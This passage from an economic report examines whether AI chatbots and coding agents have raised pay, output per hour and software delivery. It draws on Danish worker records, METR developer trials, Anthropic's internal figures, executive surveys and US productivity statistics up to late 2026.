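Humlum and Vestergaard measured the effect on pay by comparing chatbot users with similar workers in the same occupations who didn't use them. Users earned about 9 percent more if their employer encouraged chatbots and about 4 percent more if not. But they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT came out, and the gap didn't grow afterwards, so it doesn't show that chatbots raised pay.

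The estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent, or more than 3 percent in any single month. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the limit at 1 percent, so the exact limit depends on the method. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for people who said they saved over an hour a day. Among users, 97.7 percent said AI had made no difference to their pay.

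Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't change their total hours by more than 2 percent either. Young workers' share of jobs in these occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, but employers' adoption of chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of that fall. Young workers' share has also fallen in similar American occupations.

Chatbots seem to have helped some people change occupation. Users were more likely to have moved into a new one, and the pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish employees. Too few users moved to shift the average, and people often change jobs to earn more, so the faster pay growth can't all be attributed to AI.

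In contrast, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to language models, with little effect on unemployment. But it compares occupations rather than people who do and don't use AI, so something else may have raised pay in the more exposed occupations. The 11 Danish occupations' share of the country's total hours and earnings held steady at 20 percent.

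Productivity may still have risen. Pay records don't include output, and employers rarely pass on a productivity gain in full straight away. If chatbot users produced 3 percent more per hour and employers passed on a third of the gain, pay would rise by 1 percent, too little for this study to detect. The Danish data do rule out a large gain that had already reached pay or changed the number of hours employers needed. If output per hour had doubled, it would be surprising to see no change in either.

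### How a 40 percent gain shrinks to 1 percent

The table is based on a hypothetical office of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all. It starts with Noy and Zhang's result, a 40 percent cut in the time a writing task takes, and then adjusts for one obstacle at a time.

| Assumption added in each row | Hours saved a week | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone does nothing but suitable tasks and always uses AI | 1,600 | 40% |
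| Suitable tasks take up only 30 percent of the week | 480 | 12% |
| Only a fifth of the staff use AI on a given day | 96 | 2.4% |
| Checking and correcting take back a quarter of the time saved | 72 | 1.8% |
| Half of the remaining time goes into useful extra output | 36 | 0.9% |

The share of staff who use AI on a given day, a fifth, roughly matches Denmark, where 16 percent of workers used chatbots daily and the others used them weekly or less. The 30 percent, the quarter and the half are assumptions, but the fourth row can be checked against the survey. Danish users saved 3.0 percent of their hours and made up 64 percent of workers, so the saving across all workers was 1.9 percent.

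Most jobs mix work that AI can do with work that it can't. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a national survey of American workers, found that people used AI most for analysing data, interpreting information and writing, and least for manual work and dealing with people face to face. Someone who writes a report in half the time still has to attend the meeting about it and wait for a manager's approval.

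**Share of users.** This step removes four fifths of the hours left by the previous step, the largest proportional cut in the example. Bick and colleagues call American use "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use AI, but for most tasks, fewer than half of the people who do the task use AI for it. Access to the tools doesn't fully solve this. In a study of more than 7,000 knowledge workers, cited in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), everyone had access to an embedded AI assistant, but the average participant used it in only 41 percent of the weeks.

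Employers can raise these numbers. In Denmark, 41 percent of workers had tried chatbots at work when their employer did nothing to promote them, compared with 93 percent when the employer encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained people to use it. Even in the second group, only 28 percent used them daily.

AI also creates work. Between 8 and 18 percent of Danish chatbot users, depending on what their employer did, said they had taken on new tasks because of AI. About 35 percent of these tasks involved reviewing the AI's output or ensuring that its use followed the rules, and another 26 percent involved fitting AI into how the workplace operates. Some of this work is the kind of investment that produces a productivity J-curve and should shrink with time, but the reviewing may not.

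Some of the extra work falls on people who don't use AI. One in ten Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of chatbots, mostly in dealing with pupils who used them. A trial that measured only the pupils' essays would miss this work and overstate the gain.

Among Danish workers who saved time, 85 percent said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent on extra breaks. How much this raises output depends on what the other tasks are. Longer reports that nobody reads, like the insurance company's extra letters in the first section, add almost nothing to GDP.

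Book publishing shows the difference between quantity and value. Imas describes a study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. The 1,000 best new releases in each category each month were better than before, but the top 100 were not. They estimate that the benefit to readers could eventually rise by 25 to 50 percent, which would be a large gain but far smaller than the increase in the number of books.

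Trials that measure income give mixed results. In a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, Nicholas Otis and colleagues found that a GPT-4 business assistant had no significant effect on average revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while those that had been doing badly lost 8 to 10 percent. In seven experiments by Lu Fang and colleagues, customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16 percent. Some of those sales would probably have gone to competitors otherwise, in which case the economy as a whole gained less.

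Even if every worker in the 11 Danish occupations matched the last row of the table, output per hour across Denmark would rise by only about 0.2 percent, because these occupations account for a fifth of all hours. Workers in other occupations use AI too, so the national effect would be somewhat larger.

### Whether old models understate the gain

The Danish records stop in December 2024, and the call-centre tool used a language model from before ChatGPT. Today's models would surely do better on many tasks, but it is unclear how much that improvement would raise output per hour.

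Vaccaro and colleagues have some evidence that generative AI might help people less than expected. In their 2024 review, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. In the new review, which covers only generative AI, the figure is 0.53. But the experiments used different tasks, and the new review includes only peer-reviewed papers, whose models are often a year or more out of date, so we can't use the comparison to predict what the models of late 2026 would do.

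In the imaginary office, if the AI did every suitable task instantly instead of 40 percent faster, and nothing else changed, the saving before checking would rise from 96 hours a week to 240, or 6 percent of the total. If everyone also used it for every suitable task, the saving would be 30 percent, and output per hour would rise by 43 percent. By the speed-up formula, a better model would then help only if it could take on more of the week's work, so agents matter more than faster chatbots.

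Vaccaro and colleagues' own review is an example of office work that agents can now do. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 models searched for papers, screened 15,495 titles and abstracts, assessed 2,403 papers in more detail, and extracted the results from the 420 that qualified. If a researcher needed one minute per abstract, 15 minutes per paper and two hours per extraction, the same work would take about 1,700 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which would take 68 hours on the same assumptions.

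That would be a 25-fold gain, not counting the time they spent building the system. The agents' work appears good, though the checks were small. A second AI, from a different company, found no wrong figures in another sample of 30 papers. But reading papers is only part of a researcher's job, and few office tasks are as easy to specify in advance.

Reorganising work can also bring gains from simpler, non-generative AI. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, which Imas summarises, doctors used such AI to help screen mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Normally two doctors read each one. With AI, the number of readings fell by 44 percent, so each reading covered about 80 percent more women, and the doctors found 29 percent more cancers. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work, though they warn that the division may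 not have caused the improvement.

If a person still spends six minutes explaining and checking a task that used to take an hour, output per hour on that task can rise at most tenfold, however good the model is. For a hundredfold gain, the person could spend no more than 36 seconds on it.

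## Software development: where AI does the most work

Programming is currently the office work in which AI is most likely to produce very large productivity gains. Code is text, so a language model can write it directly. A computer can run the code and report errors, so an AI agent can fix many of its own mistakes without human help. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes software as by far the most advanced application of generative AI. A tenfold gain in output per hour should therefore appear among programmers before it appears among accountants or teachers.

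### The first trials

In a 2023 paper, Sida Peng and colleagues reported that programmers with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, built a simple web server in 55.8 percent less time than those without it, equivalent to 2.3 times the output per hour. Kevin Cui and colleagues later studied nearly 5,000 developers in their ordinary jobs and found that an AI assistant raised the number of pull requests they completed by 26 percent. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged.

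In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) see problems with two kinds of study. One has programmers write a basic web server, which is unlike most programming, and the AI had probably learned from many similar servers. The other counts pull requests, which come from real work, but people can split the same work into more of them.

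According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours.

### METR's measurements

Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, designed a trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. Each programmer defined a list of real jobs in advance, such as fixing a bug, so using AI couldn't inflate the count. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each job. The programmers completed 246 jobs of about two hours each, mostly using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when allowed AI.

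The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent cut and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

The setting was hard for AI. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Much of what the programmers knew about the projects wasn't written down. They accepted less than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

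In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, including agents. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones took part. The table includes two later METR studies of a different kind.

| When | Who | What METR measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 programmers | time per job with AI | 19% longer (range 2% to 39% longer) |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the same people | time per job with AI | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
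| From August 2025 | 47 new programmers | time per job with AI | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | their own estimate of extra value | 1.4 to 2 times |
| November 2026 | people on one fixed task | a newer model against an older one | 1.8 times as fast |

For the ten returning programmers, the result changed from a slowdown to a gain of about 22 percent in output per hour. METR considers this very weak evidence and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants did not submit some jobs for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several agents at once struggled to say how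 long each job had taken.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 25 percent for the programmer who gained most. That is far less than tenfold, although the people with the largest gains may have chosen not to take part in the experiment.

METR (2026) therefore used a survey that asked about speed and value separately. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value when, for example, someone uses AI to build in an hour a dashboard that would once have taken a week but wasn't worth a week's work. METR's own staff, who knew how badly programmers had judged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the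 sample may lean towards enthusiasts.

The newest study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two AI models, where earlier work compared AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. This was a pilot on one task with a clear score, which suits AI, but the gain is large for less than a year of progress in models.

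### From code to finished software

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed whole companies instead of single jobs. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover 300 million work events, such as code changes, finished tasks and calendar meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare those that had the tools with those that didn't yet, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared call-centre workers. The method relies on the firms following the same trend before adoption. That's plausible, since much of the difference in timing came from security checks, legal approval and pilots.

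In the study, assistants, which only suggest code, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 9 percent. Their effects on lines of code (12 percent) and pull requests (5 percent) could be due to chance. Agents had larger effects on all three measures.

Chen and Stratton measured finished software by counting the tasks and projects that teams marked as complete, which normally happens once the code is in use. Agents had a small, possibly zero, effect on these counts, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12 percent. The tasks didn't get bigger either, judging by a model that predicted how long each would take an engineer. Employment at the firms hardly changed.

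Demirer and colleagues found the same shrinkage in a very different sample of over 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

| Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output without it | Chen and Stratton: firms with agents | Demirer and colleagues: developers with all three kinds of tool |
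|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1.30 | 17.3 |
| Commits | 1.20 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.23 | 2.5 |
| Finished software | at most 1.12 | 1.3 (releases) |

The firm-level figures are lower partly because they average over everyone in a company, including people who rarely use the tools. The GitHub developers increased their lines of code more than tenfold but released only 30 percent more software. They also published more new apps, but use of new apps didn't increase. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users just haven't found them yet.

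They attribute this to weak links, meaning that the human work that follows AI's output limits how much gets finished. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and that human effort. A value of 1 is the constant-spending case from the first section, and 0 means the two are useful only in fixed proportions. At 0.25, if both carry equal weight and human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises finished output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by 26 percent.

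Jellyfish is more optimistic, reporting that the quarter of companies that use AI most complete twice as many pull requests as those that use it least. But these companies may have been faster before they adopted AI, a problem that Chen and Stratton's method is meant to correct for.

### Why review became the constraint

Suppose a team writes 10 changes a day and has time to review 11. If agents raise the number written to 13, the team can merge only 11 a day, a gain of 10 percent. The other two wait for review, and the backlog reaches 40 after a month. Programmers can move from writing to reviewing, but that uses up part of the time they saved.

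Reviews have also become harder. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The reviewer of an agent's code may be the first person to think about why each line is there, which someone writing code by hand usually knows already.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes a similar pattern among 22,000 developers whose work the analytics firm Faros AI tracks. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. Fiona Fung, who manages engineers on Anthropic's coding agent, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down any more. She named verification, code review and security as the new bottlenecks, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

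AI can also review code. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. When Jellyfish gave 18 engineers an AI reviewer, they more than doubled their pull requests without writing more code. The average pull request must have shrunk by about half, so the team may have delivered the same software in smaller pieces. That would make the changes easier to review, but it wouldn't double output.

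### What Anthropic reports about its own engineers

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that Claude's share passed 90 percent in September and that productivity had risen 45-fold.

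AI's share of the code is a poor measure of productivity gains. If people still wrote a fifth of the code by hand at the old speed and the rest took them no time, coding would go five times faster. An engineer who used to code for 40 percent of the week would work about 1.5 times as fast overall, or 1 / (0.6 + 0.08).

Lines of code per engineer are not a much better measure. When programmers in METR's 2025 trial could use AI, they wrote 47 percent more lines relative to the expected length of each job, but they worked more slowly. A programmer who replaces 1,000 tangled lines with 100 clear ones has improved the program. *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) argues that even delivery speed isn't productivity, which it defines as the value produced divided by the money spent. Anthropic itself says that eight times the code almost certainly overstates the true gain.

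Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the eightfold rise in code output implies for researchers' overall productivity. If coding used to take half their time and their other work had gone no faster, code output could at most have doubled without a change in the mix of work. It rose eightfold, so the mix must have changed. In his simplest model, Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers still spend half their time on code and that each line is worth as much as before. Overall productivity then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This estimate barely changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other.

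If half of the new lines add nothing, the gain falls to 4^0.5, or 2 times, and some of Kwa's colleagues think the true figure could well be lower. On the same model, a tenfold gain would need a hundred times as much code. If TecStudio's 45-fold figure refers to code, the gain would be 6.7 times, assuming the extra lines are as useful as the old ones.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the typical answer was that AI let them produce four times as much, a higher estimate than Kwa's. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, because its sample was small and people are bad at judging these effects.

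METR then spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI accounted for some 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Research also depends on computing power, so engineers could be more than twice as productive without doubling the pace of progress.

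Anthropic also said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). If that work took people no time and the rest took as long as before, output per hour would rise by 35 percent.

### Whether a maintainer would merge it

A code change has to do more than pass automatic tests to be acceptable. Becker and colleagues found that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a feature correctly, but left out documentation and tests or ignored the project's style rules, so a person had to finish the work.

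Anthropic reports that models went from a few percent to nearly 100 percent in two years on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model must fix a reported bug in a real program and pass the project's own tests. A near-perfect score doesn't show that the project's maintainers would merge the model's changes.

AI saves less time when people have to reject many of its changes. Suppose a programmer takes two hours to write a change and 20 minutes to review one written by AI. If half of the AI's changes are good enough to merge, the programmer spends an average of 40 minutes reviewing for each one merged, and so is three times as productive. If all of them were good enough, the programmer would be six times as productive. Even then, a tenfold gain would require cutting review time to 12 minutes.

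### What a tenfold gain would take

The gain from faster coding depends on how much of the week developers spend coding. Software.com monitored 250,000 developers and found that the median developer actively coded for 52 minutes a day, about 11 percent of a 40-hour week. For that developer, instant coding would raise output by only 12 percent.

The table uses a more favourable case, in which an engineer spends 16 hours a week coding, 8 reviewing and testing, and 16 on everything else, such as deciding what to build, talking to users and attending meetings. It shows how many hours the same work would take as AI speeds up more of it.

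| What AI speeds up | Coding | Review and testing | Everything else | Total hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 8 | 16 | 40 | 1 |
| Coding, 10 times | 1.6 | 8 | 16 | 25.6 | 1.6 |
| Coding, 10 times, but review takes 50% longer | 1.6 | 12 | 16 | 29.6 | 1.4 |
| Coding and review, 10 times | 1.6 | 0.8 | 16 | 18.4 | 2.2 |
| Coding and review, infinitely fast | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 2.5 |
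| Coding and review, 100 times; everything else, 4.3 times | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 4 | 10 |

Automating review as well as coding raises a team's productivity more than automating coding alone, but only to 2.5 times its original level unless the rest of the week's work also takes less time. For a tenfold gain, people would have to do all their deciding, talking and checking in about four hours a week, and for a hundredfold gain, in 24 minutes.

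AI may be able to do some of that remaining work. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked several models what they would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how things turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. Because the researcher had chosen badly in every case, the test can't show that the model has better judgement in general. A smaller team would also need fewer meetings, which the table doesn't account for.

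No team in these studies has demonstrably become ten times as productive. Anthropic writes that AI increasingly lets a company match one with ten times as many employees, but its staff put their own gain at about four times. In METR's survey, seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR reviewed the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. It doubted the claims of two others and lacked the information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive quantity of work, but METR suspected that the value of that work had risen much less.

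AI can speed up single jobs by far more than tenfold. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Even if the job took that engineer the whole month, that is a 48-fold speedup. Anthropic cites this as work that nobody would otherwise have done. Presumably the fixes weren't worth four years of an engineer's time, so the gain in value was smaller than 48-fold.

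## Company surveys and national statistics since 2022

Much of the time that office workers and programmers save with AI never turns into finished products or higher pay. Economists have also looked for AI's effect on whole firms, mostly by surveying the people who run them, and on whole economies, using official statistics on output and hours.

### What executives report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers working with central banks asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of the firms used AI, most often to write text. Yet 89 percent of the executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent saw no effect on employment. Two thirds of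 the executives used AI themselves, and usage averaged 1.5 hours a week.

They expected more from the next three years, when they thought AI would raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent, with output up by 0.8 percent and employment down by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. That productivity gain is less than half a percent a year, and at that pace AI alone would take about 500 years to raise output per hour tenfold. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25 percent. Employees in the United States expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

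To answer such a question, an executive has to imagine how the firm would have done without AI. Sales per employee can easily change by several percent a year for other reasons, so few executives would notice a gain of 1 percent over three years. "No impact" therefore probably means no impact large enough to notice. But the executives could hardly have missed a doubling of sales per employee, so the survey rules out very large gains at nine firms in ten.

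Productivity gains also differ widely between firms. In July 2026, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, sorted companies into three groups, as 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Most haven't used AI on a large scale. Some have become less productive for now, because they hired people to work out how to use AI and have no extra output yet. Perhaps one in ten has learned how to use it and gained a lot. If that tenth had become 10 percent more productive and the other firms hadn't changed, the average gain would be about 1 percent.

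In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, Salomé Baslandze and colleagues describe their survey of 734 senior finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of American companies, about AI's effects. They calculated that AI added about 0.6 percent to revenue per employee in 2025. The executives thought the gain was larger than the revenue figures supported, according to Fortune (2026), and the researchers attribute the gap to "delayed output realizations", meaning that staff get faster first and the extra sales follow later. That is plausible, but the extra sales may never arrive. Executives also have to rely partly on their staff's estimates, and METR's programmers showed how wrong those can be.

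Iñaki Aldasoro of the Bank for International Settlements and colleagues used the accounts of more than 12,000 firms, rather than opinions, and estimated that adopting AI raises a European firm's labour productivity by 4 percent. Larger and more productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, so comparing firms that use it with firms that don't would be misleading. Instead, they matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the American firms' adoption rate to predict whether the European one would adopt. This is the same idea as predicting robot use from the amount of welding and lifting in an industry. The method fails if the kinds of firm that adopt AI in America were going to do better in Europe anyway, for example because large firms with good software recovered faster from the pandemic.

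The 4 percent gain came from more equipment and software per worker, and the firms didn't cut jobs. It is a one-off rise in output per hour for firms that adopt AI. If firms employing half of all workers adopted AI, output per hour across the economy would be about 2 percent higher.

### American output per hour since 2019

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour at American businesses outside farming grew at a yearly rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (8 December 2026). Output grew at the same rate, and hours didn't change.

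Longer averages are more informative. BLS compares the current business cycle, which began in the last quarter of 2019, with the previous one and the long run.

| Growth in output per hour, per year | Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | Late 2007 to late 2019 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses outside farming | 2.3% | 1.5% | 2.2% (since 1947) |
| Manufacturing | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.0% (since 1987) |

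Output per hour in the United States has grown 2.3 percent a year instead of 1.5, which has made it about 5 percent higher than it would otherwise be. That rate is also well above the 1.8 percent Brynjolfsson needs to win his bet with Gordon. But it only matches the US average since 1947, and the 2010s now look like the unusual period. At 2.3 percent a year, output per hour would take 101 years to rise tenfold.

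Manufacturing has hardly shared in this growth. Its output per hour has risen by only about 2 percent in total since 2019, and it fell by 0.1 percent in the latest year. Robots are most common in factories, so these figures weaken the case that machines will soon transform physical work. BLS measures factory output differently from business output as a whole, so the two rows of the table are not exactly comparable, but a gap of two percentage points a year is too large for the difference in method to explain entirely.

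### Single quarters and first estimates

The 4.9 percent is an annual rate, which BLS calculates by working out what the three-month change would come to if it continued for a year. Output per hour rose by about 1.2 percent in the quarter itself. Annualising also multiplies any error by four. BLS first estimated the quarter's growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, then raised its estimate of output by 0.3 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the increase to 4.9 percent.

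One strong quarter can also follow several ordinary ones. Output per hour rose by 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter (BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the first estimate), so the three quarters before the latest one must have averaged only about 1.6 percent. The last quarter also slightly affects the average since 2019, which would be 2.2 percent if the period had ended in June.

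The same thing happened a year earlier. In January 2026 BLS announced that output per hour had grown by 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and in March it raised the figure to 5.2 percent. BLS must later have cut the figure to below 4.9 percent, because otherwise the latest quarter would not be the fastest since 2020.

Different ways of measuring output also give different results. In the latest quarter, output per hour rose by 8.9 percent at nonfinancial companies, against 4.9 percent at all nonfarm businesses. Some of the difference is probably measurement error. Nonfinancial companies produce a large part of all business output, so their productivity could hardly have grown nearly twice as fast as the total unless productivity fell in the rest.

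John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in May 2026 that it is "extraordinarily difficult" to identify shifts in productivity growth as they happen, and that a lasting rise at first looks much like a temporary one (Reuters, *Fed's Williams*, 2026). Forecasters in 1997, for example, missed the computer boom.

### Brynjolfsson, Furman and the Federal Reserve staff

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible". BLS had just cut its estimate of the jobs the American economy added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing well. The same output from fewer workers means higher productivity. He calculated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade, and concluded that the economy was moving from investing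 in AI to a "harvest phase", the rising part of the productivity J-curve.

The cut in jobs removed 403,000 jobs, about a quarter of one percent of the total, so it can have raised productivity growth by only about a quarter of a point. The official figures released in March gave him only partial support. BLS reported that output per hour was 2.8 percent higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, which is close to his number. But average output per hour was only 2.2 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, after growth of 3.0 percent in 2024, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, so on that measure productivity growth slowed in the year of the supposed take-off.

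Brynjolfsson wanted several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He also has an interest in the answer, because he has a bet with Gordon and co-founded an AI consulting firm (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, took the opposite view that month and wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", adapting Solow's joke about computers.

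Furman partly agrees with Brynjolfsson. In July he thought AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total to American output per hour since 2019, or about a tenth of the extra gain in that period. He expected growth to settle near 2.5 percent a year and rejected the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for. By November he could see a small effect of AI on what the economy can produce, but only "if you squint", and he called the signs "debatable and not large" (Furman 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*).

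Federal Reserve staff economists are more doubtful about AI's effect so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of the analysis by June, before the strong third quarter. They also think AI will probably have large and lasting effects eventually, so they disagree with Brynjolfsson mostly about timing.

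The timing supports the Fed economists' view. Syverson dates the start of the faster growth to mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, when spending on AI was tiny compared with the economy. He suggests it may have started instead because unusually many Americans changed jobs and started businesses during the pandemic. People who move to a job that suits them better, or to a more efficient firm, raise output per hour without any new technology. AI could still have become the main cause later, which Syverson thinks becomes more plausible the longer the fast growth lasts.

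Another explanation is that many firms, after struggling to hire in 2021, kept staff they didn't need. When business grew, they could produce more with the same people, and output per hour rose. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for this view. Part of its evidence is the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's estimate of TFP, which removes the effect of working the same people and machines harder. This adjusted TFP grew only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5 percent. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that TFP hadn't driven the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 either, and had since been falling.

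Syverson, however, finds the same pickup in TFP as in output per hour. He compares the years since 2022 with the 2010s, while the think tank looks at a single year, so both could be right. The J-curve also means that official TFP may be too low at present. The argument about hoarded staff is easier to test, because it implies that productivity growth will slow once firms have used up their spare capacity. That test may come soon, as American hours worked have risen by only 0.2 percent in the past year.

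### Building data centres and using AI

AI could raise output because companies produce more by using it, or because other companies build data centres to run it. Only the use of AI could lead to a tenfold gain, but the construction is much easier to see.

Data centres and the computers and network equipment in them now cost about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of American GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, about a study by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, reports a projected total of $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032. That is more, relative to the economy, than was spent on the railways or in the telecoms boom of the 1990s.

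Most of this money is spent on imported equipment. If an American firm buys a $30,000 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so GDP doesn't change. Furman estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 data-centre investment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its 2015–22 trend, and that about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Share prices had risen with it, which makes people feel richer and spend more, and including this effect brings the increase to about 0.6 percent. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) makes the same point about imports for the latest quarter.

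A year earlier, Furman had circulated a figure of 92 percent for the share of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025 that came from investment in information-processing equipment and software, according to Fortune (2025). That figure compares all such spending, including imports, with growth that was weak at the time. Furman warned even then that the economy would have grown without the boom, since interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. The estimate of 0.3 percent is a better measure of the boom's own effect.

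The building boom explains little of the rise in productivity. Even if the additional 0.6 percent of GDP had required no extra hours of work, it would have raised output per hour by only about 0.6 percent, compared with an extra gain of about 5 percent since 2019. The true contribution is smaller because people did work more, and unemployment fell by 0.3 points in Furman's simulation. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a point lower in the following year, according to the model.

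Once a data centre is running, it affects output per hour in another way, because it sells computing with very few staff. By Sichel's formula from the 1990s, if AI equipment earned 1 percent of national income and its quantity grew by 50 percent a year, it would add half a percentage point a year to growth. Much of that would show up as higher output per hour, while TFP might not change. This could happen without any office worker getting faster, as long as customers keep paying for the computing.

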